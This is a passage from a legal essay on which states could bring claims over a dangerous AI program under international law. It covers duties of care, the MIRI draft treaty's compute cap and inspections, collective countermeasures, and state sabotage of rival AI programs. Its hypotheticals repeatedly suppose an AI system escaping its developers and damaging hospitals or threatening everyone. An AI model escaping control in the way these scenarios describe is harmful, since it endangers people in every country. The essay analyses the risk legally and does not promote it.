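D could avoid much of this problem by complaining about the danger to A's own population. A system that could kill everyone could kill people in A, who are plainly within A's jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue Myanmar even though none of the victims were Gambian. If the same reasoning applies to the Covenant, D could demand that A regulate the company to protect people in A, which would also protect people in D. A might still object that its residents should first seek a remedy in its courts.

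For AI, the most important state outside the Covenant is China, which signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and therefore binds every state. Their argument is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing but much less certain for a duty to regulate companies against remote dangers, because most of the support for that duty comes from courts and committees interpreting treaties. A claim under this duty would therefore have a firmer basis if State A were the United States than if it were China.

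If the duty covers AI, it is fairly easy to argue that A owes it to all the other parties to the Covenant. The Court mentioned the basic rights of the human person in 1970, so the duty's importance is not in doubt. A also cannot protect its population from a dangerous laboratory for the benefit of only one foreign government. D does not need to identify a common good like the atmosphere, because the parties' shared interest is clear from the treaty. The Human Rights Committee has said that every party has a legal interest in the others' performance.

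But no state easily counts as injured under this duty. Human rights obligations are not usually interdependent, and they mainly benefit people rather than governments. B might count as injured if the earlier system had killed B's citizens. C and D would be non-injured states.

### From a danger to a disaster

Suppose instead that no system from A's program has ever harmed anybody, so B is in the same position as C and D. A's duty is unchanged. If A owes this duty to all states, B, C and D are probably all non-injured states that can demand that A start regulating the company. None of them can claim compensation, because none has lost anything.

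Suppose that an earlier system disabled hospital computers in B, and that engineers stopped it before it reached any other country. B would be an injured state, but it would still have to prove that A had failed to take care. The harm would also have to be "significant", which the International Law Commission understood as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Patient deaths or hospital closures would easily qualify.

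B could then claim the cost of repairing the computers and compensation for other losses the breach caused. If A had still not changed its rules, B, C and D could all demand that it do so. The incident would help their case, because A would find it harder to say that another escape was unforeseeable.

Finally, suppose a later system escapes and causes serious damage in every country. All three states would be injured, because each would have suffered harm on its own territory. A could not defeat their claims by arguing that the damage was universal. If the damage came from one system, causation would be simpler to prove than in a climate case, although each claimant would have to connect its losses to A's failure to regulate. A probably could not afford to compensate the whole world, and it would have suffered damage itself.

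The table assumes that A owes a duty of care to all states and breaches it by failing to regulate.

| Facts | Injured states | Non-injured states | What injured states may claim | What non-injured states may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger but no harm | Probably none | B, C and D | Not applicable | An end to the breach and, if needed, assurances |
| Harm contained in B | B | C and D | An end to the breach, assurances if needed, and reparation for B's own losses | An end to the breach, assurances if needed, and reparation for B |
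| Serious harm in every country | B, C and D | None | The same remedies, with each state claiming for its own losses | Not applicable |

If A instead owes the duty only to states that its program has harmed, C and D have no claim until the third situation. If A breaches the duty only once harm occurs, nobody can claim in the first situation.

### Whether equal exposure injures every state or none

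The most doubtful entry in the table is that a danger alone injures no state. A danger that falls equally on all states specially affects none of them. It could still injure all of them if the duty were interdependent, but that is unlikely under customary law. Other governments have good reasons to control their own laboratories whether or not A controls its own, and A's neglect does not release them from their duties.

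D would do better to argue that A owes each country individually a duty to take care not to harm that country's territory. The number of other countries in danger would then be irrelevant, as with Australia's complaint about French fallout on its soil. If neglect alone breaches this duty, A breaches its duty to D before anything happens there.

A could answer that fallout had at least reached Australia. That difference is real, but it affects when a breach occurs, not to whom A owes the duty. If A denied that the climate ruling covered AI, it would be insisting that the duty exists only between pairs of states, which would support D's claim that A owed the duty to D individually. To answer both arguments, A would have to show that a state breaches the duty only when harm occurs.

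The main weakness of D's argument is that every state would be injured whenever one government neglected a dangerous laboratory, a result the International Law Commission abandoned after its 1996 draft. A court would therefore probably treat states facing an equal danger as non-injured, but the inconvenience of D's result is not an adequate answer to the argument.

D has a stronger claim to individual injury if A fails to warn it. The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention require a state planning a hazardous activity to notify and consult the states likely to be affected. A can do this for one country and not for another, so if it found a serious risk to other countries and told only its allies, D could argue that A had broken a duty owed to D itself.

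Courts have mostly recognized such duties in environmental disputes. In the *MOX Plant* case, about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, an international tribunal said in 2001 that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the plant's risks. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution against AI would require similar cooperation. Such a claim would give D information that could help it prepare its own defences or prove a larger claim later, but it would not halt the program.

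### The rival and the defenceless state

C might argue that A's breach specially affects it because the two are rivals. If C spends money on safety while A does not, C could lose sales, military advantage or both. Most countries have no advanced AI program, so this effect distinguishes C from them.

But whether a state is specially affected depends partly on the purpose of the obligation, and the duty to prevent transboundary harm protects people, property and the environment, not a country's competitive position. By the same reasoning, a shipping company that pays to avoid polluting the sea may lose business to one that does not, but this does not make its home state a victim of pollution.

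C would have a better case if the danger fell mainly on C. Suppose A's company had trained the system to find weaknesses in C's power grid. If the system escaped, it might attack C first, and that danger would set C apart from other countries. C's case would depend on evidence about the system, not on the rivalry itself.

A could also object that C runs an equally dangerous program. That would not by itself excuse A, just as one state's failure to limit emissions does not excuse another's. But A could bring a counterclaim, if the Court had jurisdiction over it, and C might have to accept the same inspections it demanded from A. C therefore has less reason than D to sue.

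D argues that it cannot protect itself. It may have few computer security experts and depend on foreign companies to run its hospitals and banks, so the same attack could do more damage there than in a richer country. The climate opinion somewhat supports this argument, since the Court seemed to treat particularly vulnerable states as injured.

However, many of the 111 countries that first joined an international discussion on AI in July 2026 probably have weak defences too. If most countries are about as exposed as D, its weakness does not distinguish it from them. D could succeed only if it showed something more specific, for example that its entire health service depended on software the system was known to attack.

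D's claim to be specially affected is also weaker the more complete the catastrophe. During a wave of cyberattacks, a rich country might restore its hospitals within days while D's stayed closed for months, so D's weakness would add to the harm it suffered. But if a system threatened to kill everyone, better-defended countries might fare no better, and D would be no more affected than C.

### Which courts could hear a claim

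The United States, China, France, South Korea, Russia and Israel have no general declaration in force accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, so D could not simply sue any of them there over AI. Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and India have such declarations, but with exceptions.

Britain's declaration, for example, excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, so Barbados could not use it to sue Britain over a British laboratory. A claimant must also give Britain at least six months' notice and must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction at least a year before suing. A state that accepted jurisdiction only when it became alarmed would therefore have to wait, even if the danger was urgent. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such declarations, so many countries in D's position would need to make one first.

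Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human rights law because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. This advantage is greatest in Europe, where one party to the European Convention on Human Rights can sue another before the European Court of Human Rights without needing its separate consent. Germany could sue France or Britain for failing to protect that country's own residents from a dangerous AI program. D could not bring such a case unless it was a party to the Convention.

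For the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Covenant's procedure for complaints between states. The United States accepted this procedure when it ratified the Covenant, but only for complaints from states that have also accepted it. If D has done so, it could complain that the United States had failed to protect life. The Human Rights Committee could try to help the two governments reach a settlement, but it could not issue a binding judgment. D could not use this procedure against China, because China is not a party to the Covenant.

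### An advisory opinion on AI

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without A's consent. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets it ask about any legal question, and no government can veto the request. The request would not need the near-unanimous support that Vanuatu won for its climate question. In 2017 the Assembly voted 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to ask for an opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, although Britain and the United States opposed the request.

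No request for an opinion on AI appears to have reached the Court by early December 2026. But Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that lawyers should respond to warnings from the heads of technology companies with urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

A might object that an advisory opinion would decide its dispute with D without its consent. In 1923, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice declined a request partly for that reason, when Russia refused to take part in proceedings about its dispute with Finland over Eastern Carelia. But the present Court has never refused a General Assembly request on this ground. A general question about all states' duties would be safer than one about a named company or country.

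The climate opinion also shows how much the wording of a request matters. In 2023 the Assembly asked about states that had already caused significant harm, and the Court left some doubt about the legal consequences when there is only a risk of harm. In a request on AI, the Assembly could ask directly whether a government breaches its duty by failing to regulate a system that has not yet harmed anyone. It could also ask whether an equal danger to all states makes them injured states under Article 42 or only lets them claim under Article 48.

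Such a request carries a risk for the states that support it. The Court says it cannot anticipate future law, so it might find that no existing duty on AI goes as far as they hope. It might also avoid the hardest question, as it did in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. Although an opinion finding no duty would not bind anyone, A would quote it in reply to later complaints.

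## A treaty limiting dangerous AI: who would be injured by a breach

Under existing law, a state that faces the same AI danger as everyone else must first prove that a duty of care exists, and even then it would probably be a non-injured state. A treaty could remove both difficulties. It could set a fixed limit, so that a state could prove a breach by showing that another party had exceeded it, and it could make every other party an injured state.

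No such treaty exists, but there are published drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

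### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Article IV sets the main limit. No party may train an AI system using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a million billion billion), or permit a company to do so. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the cap. Parties must move any cluster larger than that into declared facilities within 120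 days and let inspectors in.

For State D, which has no AI program, a cap is much easier to rely on than a duty of care. D would only have to show how many operations State A's company had used and that A had permitted the run, without estimating the probability of a disaster or showing what a careful government would have done. Because the draft uses the word "permit", A would have one defence, that the company had hidden the run from regulators who had inspected it properly. But once A discovers the run, the draft requires A to report and halt it.

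Under the dispute procedure, any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. At first the Council's only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself, much as South Africa could once block League of Nations decisions about its own mandate. The dispute article does not give any court jurisdiction.

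The draft does not specify which parties a breach would injure, so the general tests in Articles 42 and 48 would apply. The omission is unsurprising, since *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's online version of the same text, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law".

### Is the cap an interdependent obligation?

The cap seems to be an interdependent obligation, one that each party performs only because the others do. A government that observed it would give up systems that could strengthen its economy and armed forces, and would open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI. They think the closest Chinese competitor might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and they warn that if one country left the treaty to race ahead, others might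 follow. A government could hardly be expected to keep to the cap after a rival had broken it on a large scale.

MIRI's own *Summary* (2026) suggests an objection. It starts from the view that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. A government that believed this would have good reason not to build such a system, whatever its rivals did. The cap would then resemble the ban on torture, which a state must obey even if other states do not, and a breach would not legally injure the other parties.

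But governments could sign the treaty without sharing MIRI's view, and many would probably see the cap as a bargain in which each party accepts the limit because the others do. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect AI systems to be dangerous, given current algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, so it would prohibit many useful systems that a government could probably build without endangering itself. It would be unreasonable to expect one party to go without those systems while another sold them.

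D would never have come near the cap anyway. Under Article 42, the breach must radically change the position of *all* the other states, so A could argue that a breach that does not affect D's conduct injures nobody. The International Law Commission's examples count against this strict reading. Most countries in nuclear-free zones could not have built a bomb, and many parties to the Antarctic Treaty have never claimed territory there, but the Commission still thought a breach of these treaties could injure every other party.

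### Ten parties, one violator and one outsider

Suppose ten states, including A, C and D, have joined a treaty based on the MIRI draft, and State B has not. The table shows how different breaches by A would affect the other states.

| What State A does | The nine other parties | State B, outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a company train a system with 100 times the permitted operations | Probably all injured | No claim under the treaty |
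| Lets a company exceed the cap by a tenth | Probably non-injured | No claim under the treaty |
| Conceals a laboratory accident | Non-injured, except any party that the concealment specially affects | No claim under the treaty |
| Punishes a whistleblower | Non-injured | No claim under the treaty |

After the first breach, each of the nine could demand that A stop the run and guarantee not to allow another. Each could also ask A to have the finished model destroyed, and could consider countermeasures.

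A run that exceeded the cap by a tenth would still use less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model available in 2025, so it would hardly change anyone's position. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would make it easier to prove a violator's purpose, but a small breach would still not radically change the position of the other parties.

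Duties to report accidents work differently from the cap. If A conceals an accident, the other parties lose a warning but can keep reporting their own accidents, so they would be non-injured states with a common interest in the information. One of them might still be specially affected, for example if the system had entered its hospital computers and a prompt report would have given it time to disconnect them.

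The draft also requires parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These duties mainly benefit individuals, as human rights duties do, and one government's retaliation against a whistleblower does not release another from its promise. But the other parties also depend on whistleblowers and inspectors to check that everyone is observing the cap. If A silenced every likely witness or refused all inspections, the others could no longer trust it and could argue much more strongly that A had injured them all.

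B is not a party to the treaty, so it has no claim under it even if an earlier system from A's program has damaged B. A treaty gives rights to an outsider only if the parties intend it to and the outsider agrees, although the law presumes agreement unless the outsider objects. B could still rely on the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm, but that claim would be uncertain. B also would not breach the treaty if a company in B trained the same forbidden system.

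Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might fall somewhere between a party and a non-party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a declaration could create duties for Taiwan without giving it a party's right to complain of a breach.

### What governments have agreed so far

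The closest existing text to such a treaty is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, but any country may join the convention. Twenty countries and the EU have signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but China has not. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so no state can yet invoke it against another.

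Even once in force, the convention would be of limited use against a dangerous AI program. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A secret training run might therefore fall completely outside the convention.

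Where the convention applies, its duties mostly protect people's rights. Each party must, for example, have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems. If A failed to do this, the other parties would probably be non-injured states, by the same reasoning that let Belgium sue Senegal over torture. But they could not take A to court under the convention alone. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and a conference of all the parties can help them reach a friendly settlement.

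The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration. Its signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced models, published test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither list includes the United States or China. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

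Almost everything about the Paris Call suggests that governments did not mean it to create legal duties. Companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft signed it alongside heads of government. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not, a discrepancy that governments would be unlikely to accept in a treaty. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement", and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared as a press release. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding, however. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement.

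If France ignored the Paris Call, Norway could criticize it but would have no legal claim. In the declaration, the governments recognized that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but they did not agree on an answer.

Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal, which the government hopes to have agreed during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office describes its four aims as human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes. The government has not said whether it wants a treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 normally issues political statements, and one on AI would give no state a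 legal claim, whoever supported it. If governments did turn the compact into a treaty, its wording would affect which states a breach injured. A fixed limit on training could be interdependent, so that a breach would injure every other party, while a general duty to keep humans in control would more likely make the other parties non-injured states.

### When a leader's promise is binding

A state can bind itself without a treaty, as France did in 1974 by publicly promising to end its atmospheric nuclear tests. The promise must show an intention to accept a legal duty, and the International Court of Justice has since been harder to persuade. Rwanda's justice minister had said that the country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties, but in 2006 the Court found this statement too general to be binding, partly because it gave no precise date.

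A 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali shows another limit. Mali's president had told journalists that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if the commission put the border through Mali's capital. A chamber of the Court held that this was not a binding promise. It reasoned that the two neighbours could have signed an agreement instead, whereas France had no other way to commit itself to the whole world.

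A president's remark about AI during treaty negotiations would probably not bind the country, because the negotiators could put the commitment in the treaty instead. Burnham's statement that humans must always retain control over AI does not bind Britain either, because it was an appeal to all nations and did not specify what Britain would do.

Suppose the president of state A told the UN General Assembly that no company in A would train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations before 2030, and that other governments could rely on this. The promise would probably bind A, and other states could probably claim as non-injured states if A broke it. If A made the promise on condition that state C did the same, and C publicly agreed, the two would have something close to a treaty, and C could claim as an injured state.

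### Drafting choices that decide who can act

The simplest improvement to the MIRI draft would be to add a sentence stating which parties a breach injures. It could provide that exceeding the cap or refusing an inspection injures every other party, and that other breaches injure only the parties they specially affect. Article XII comes close to this, because in it the parties recognize that building superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, but a threat to everyone is not enough to make an obligation interdependent.

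An interdependent cap could also defeat the treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one serious violation could allow the nine other parties to suspend their own compliance and start training forbidden systems. The draft's article on withdrawal requires 12 months' notice and the removal or disabling of large chip clusters, but does not mention suspension. States may exclude the right to suspend, so the treaty could treat every party as injured by a breach and still forbid them to exceed the cap in response.

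A clause giving a court jurisdiction would help most against powerful states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute article, lets two parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. To bring a case alone, D would need a clause like the one in the Genocide Convention, and the treaty would have to forbid reservations like those the United States and China made to that clause.

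But a court alone would be too slow. The Gambia waited seven years for its final judgment against Myanmar and more than two months for an interim order. A company might finish a training run in that time. A council could act sooner, but that wouldn't help D if A could veto the decision. Excluding the accused state from the vote would solve this, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

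The draft is most permissive on self-help. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. These are supposed to be a last resort, but the Executive Council reviews them only after a party has acted. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

Countermeasures may not involve force, so military strikes would not qualify. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, but under the UN Charter that right arises when an armed attack occurs. Many governments reject a right to strike first at a distant danger. The Charter prevails over other treaties, so ten parties could not authorize themselves to bomb a data centre in B, which never joined. A safer clause would rule out force without Security Council approval and require an independent finding of breach before any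 party took lesser measures.

### The case against making every party an injured state

If nearly every state joined and A broke the cap, each of the other governments could decide for itself whether A was guilty and how to respond. A might face contradictory demands, and settling with one government would not stop the rest. Some would have their own motives, and C, for example, could use a doubtful accusation to disrupt a competitor.

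Mistakes about breaches would also be likely, since training runs are much easier to hide than missiles. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons that did not exist. A treaty that gave every party remedies based on its own intelligence would risk similar errors, and governments with large AI industries might refuse to join for that reason.

Injured status would add little to D's practical power. D mainly wants the run to stop, which it could demand as a non-injured state, and a small country can rarely hurt a large one with countermeasures.

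These are good reasons to restrict countermeasures, but weaker reasons to deny that every party is injured. If only the Executive Council could complain, nobody could act when the United States or China broke the cap, and those breaches would matter most. D would also benefit from a claim of its own, because A and C could not bargain it away. The best compromise would probably be to treat every party as injured by a serious breach of the cap, but allow no countermeasures until a body on which A had no vote had found A in breach.

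## Countermeasures by states that are not injured

If no treaty sets out how other states may respond to a breach, a government that wants to pressure State A must rely on the general law of countermeasures. Under Article 49 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may stop performing an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer ends the breach and makes reparation. Suppose a system from A's AI program has damaged State B, and their aviation treaty requires a year's notice before either ends flights. B could ban A's airlines at once. The treaty would stay in force, but the ban would be lawful as long as A failed to comply.

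States C and D are probably non-injured states, and Article 54 leaves open whether they could ban the flights too.

Whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures matters only for acts that would otherwise break a duty to A. Any state may recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or refuse to buy A's AI services if no treaty obliges it to buy them. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A state can use retorsion even if it is not injured and the other state has done nothing wrong.

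### The compromise of 2001

A draft from 2000 would have given non-injured states a right to take countermeasures at the request of an injured state, or on their own initiative after a serious breach of a duty owed to the whole international community. In the UN General Assembly, six governments supported the idea, thirteen opposed it and ten urged caution. Some governments did not want the articles to mention countermeasures at all, because powerful states had long used reprisals against weak ones.

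The International Law Commission replaced the draft with a neutral clause, Article 54, which states only that the chapter on countermeasures does not prejudice the right of non-injured states to take "lawful measures". The Commission chose this phrase instead of "countermeasures" to avoid prejudging whether such states may take countermeasures. A state that relies on Article 54 must therefore show from another source that its measure is lawful. *The Emergence of Collective Countermeasures*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, stresses that the Commission refused to either authorize or prohibit third-party countermeasures.

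The Commission had looked at what states had done in practice. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda, accusing its government of genocide. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, Western countries suspended the landing rights of Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in their aviation treaties. Other countries imposed trade sanctions on Argentina in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, and froze Iraqi assets in 1990 after the invasion of Kuwait. The Commission described this practice as "limited and rather embryonic" and found "no clearly recognized entitlement" for non-injured states to take countermeasures.

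Custom also depends on what states believe to be lawful, so the number of cases was only part of the difficulty. In 1998 Britain wanted to stop Yugoslav flights because of the repression in Kosovo. It first planned to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement required, but then banned the flights immediately, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds". This was hardly a claim of legal right. When the Netherlands suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which is a ground from the law of treaties rather than the law of countermeasures.

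Several scholars think the Commission was too cautious. Martin Dawidowicz, who wrote a book on the subject, counted at least five more collective responses between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that customary law now permits third-party countermeasures. There is certainly more state practice than the Commission acknowledged, but most of it comes from Western states. Dawidowicz also had to infer those states' legal beliefs from their conduct, and a government may break a treaty knowing that it is probably acting unlawfully. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute to states legal views they had not expressed. Chatham House still describes the law as unsettled, which seems the fairest assessment.

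### The frozen Russian reserves

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), about €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Russia still owns the assets but cannot use them.

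A stronger case for third-party countermeasures than Russia's war in Ukraine is unlikely to arise. Aggression breaches a duty owed to every state, and Ukraine is plainly an injured state that wants other countries to act. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression, so the governments that froze Russian money were not relying only on their own opinion that a breach had occurred.

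Even so, those governments have seldom called the freeze a countermeasure. The Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) explains that the EU first treated it as one of its "restrictive measures", its usual term for sanctions, which all 27 members had to renew every six months. In December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis, a treaty clause about economic emergencies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) refers to "serious economic difficulties" caused by Russia's actions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the practical reason for the move was that a single government could have vetoed the next renewal and forced the EU to return the assets.

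Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the new regulation violates the EU treaties, because the freeze is still foreign policy and the Council adopted it by majority vote. That objection concerns the EU's powers over its own members. Whether the freeze complies with EU law does not determine whether it breaks a duty to Russia.

It is also unclear whether the EU needs the defence of countermeasures. A central bank's property is immune from the jurisdiction of foreign courts, but lawyers disagree about whether this immunity protects it from a freeze that a government orders without going to court. If it does not, the EU's freeze may be retorsion, and we could learn little about countermeasures from its nearly five years in force.

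Confiscating the money would much more clearly need a legal defence. Hathaway, Mills and Poston (2023), in *War Reparations*, argue for using countermeasures to pay for the damage to Ukraine, and note that the United States and Canada have passed laws permitting seizure. The main objection is that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. A government can lift a freeze, but it cannot easily return money that Ukraine has spent. One reply is that Russia owes Ukraine reparation anyway, so it would lose nothing if the amount were deducted from its debt. This reply has some force, but it changes the purpose of the measure. The Commission meant countermeasures to press a wrongdoer to pay, and confiscation would collect the payment without the wrongdoer's cooperation.

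The United States reportedly tried to avoid the uncertainty about Article 54 by suggesting that allies which had financed Ukraine's economy and army were themselves "specially affected" by the aggression, and so counted as injured states. This argument is weak because those allies chose to give the money. By the same reasoning, State C could make itself an injured state by spending heavily on defences against A's AI system.

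In 2026 the Russian central bank asked the EU's General Court to review the December regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). In September the bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to state-owned Sputnik International's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

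EU governments could not agree to use the assets themselves, although income from them has gone to support Ukraine. Four EU countries renewed the push to use the assets in August (Euronews, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). In November, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen instead proposed a €45 billion loan backed by joint debt (Euronews, *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt*, 2026). The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). A summit on 27 November ended after 14 hours with no deal on the loan and the assets still in dispute (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

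The case gives little support to a customary right to take third-party countermeasures, because most of the governments involved have avoided claiming one, even with an obvious breach and a victim that wants other states to act. The EU's hesitation does not prove that its members think confiscation would be unlawful, since some also worry about the cost and about frightening other countries' central banks away from the euro.

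### Helping the victim of a cyber operation

Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states that were not directly injured could take countermeasures to support a victim. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) contrasts her position with a document the French armed forces ministry published soon afterwards, stating that "collective counter-measures are not authorised".

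Other governments have since joined one of these two sides or taken positions between them. New Zealand said in December 2020 that it was "open to the proposition" that victims could seek such help in limited circumstances, as Schack notes. Costa Rica went further in 2023, accepting countermeasures by other states when the breach concerns a duty owed to all or when the injured state asks for help. Ireland, Italy and Poland accept them for duties owed to all, while Canada and China reject them.

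Part of the disagreement arises because "collective countermeasures" refers to two different things. In *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law* (EJIL: Talk!), Jackson and Paddeu distinguish countermeasures in the general interest from what they call proxy countermeasures. If Russia commits aggression against Ukraine, it breaches a duty to every state, so a third country that responds is defending an obligation also owed to it. If Russia violates Estonia's sovereignty through a cyber operation, it probably breaches a duty owed only to Estonia. An American countermeasure at Estonia's request would be a proxy countermeasure, because the United States would be breaching its own duties to Russia over an obligation that Russia did not owe to the United States.

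Jackson and Paddeu conclude that international law does not currently permit proxy countermeasures. They found no state practice in favour, and the Commission discussed acting at a victim's request only in connection with duties owed to a wider group. Proxy countermeasures differ from collective self-defence, in which allies may help a state under armed attack, although supporters often compare the two. The ban on force is a duty owed to all, so each ally already has a legal interest in it, and the victim's request limits what the allies may do. With a proxy countermeasure, the request would have to create the right to act. Jackson and Paddeu also give the example of a builder who breaks a contract with one customer. That customer cannot authorize a second customer to stop paying the builder under a separate contract.

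The concern behind the proposal is still serious. A small country may have no cyber experts and few foreign assets to freeze, so it can do little with its right to take countermeasures unless someone helps. A reader commenting on the EJIL: Talk! article pointed out that Mexico once raised a similar problem at the World Trade Organization, where it proposed letting a country that had won the right to retaliate transfer that right to another member.

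A more modest solution is for other states to help the victim take its own countermeasures. In Chatham House's view, they may do this within certain limits, and Canada accepts such help although it rejects third-party countermeasures. The limits are hard to draw. If C's experts advised B and B's officials then acted, B would be taking the countermeasure. If C's own agency carried out the operation, C would need its own justification.

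Whether C could lawfully take countermeasures against A would depend on the duty that A had broken. If A owed a duty of care only to B, C would be taking a proxy countermeasure and would probably be acting unlawfully. If A owed the duty to every state, C would be defending an obligation owed to it too, and Article 54 leaves open whether its countermeasure would be lawful.

### Could sabotage of an AI program be a countermeasure?

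Some strategists expect states to go much further than banning flights. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect sabotage partly because a state that lost control of its AI in a race would endanger all the others.

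Their argument is about what states will do to protect themselves and does not depend on the law of countermeasures. But a government that disabled a foreign AI program would want a legal defence, and an obvious one is that the sabotage was a countermeasure. The table shows where sabotage falls among the ways C or D might pressure A.

| Act by C or D | Would it otherwise break a duty to A? | May a non-injured state do it? |
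|---|---|---|
| Recall an ambassador or end voluntary aid | No | Yes |
| Refuse to sell AI chips when no treaty requires the sale | No | Yes |
| Ban A's airlines without the notice a treaty requires | Yes | Unsettled |
| Freeze A's central bank reserves | Disputed | Yes if it breaks no duty, otherwise unsettled |
| Disable A's AI program without using force | Probably, but states disagree about the rule | Unsettled at best |
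| Attack a data centre by force | Yes | Not as a countermeasure |

States disagree about whether one state may disable another's program because they disagree about when a cyber intrusion is unlawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three groups. France and the African Union regard any unauthorized access to a country's networks by another state as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in this field. Disabling a program would cause a loss of functionality, so the first two groups would consider it unlawful unless the state that did it had a defence. A government that took Britain's view might not need a defence, but it would find it harder to complain if A did the same to that government's laboratories.

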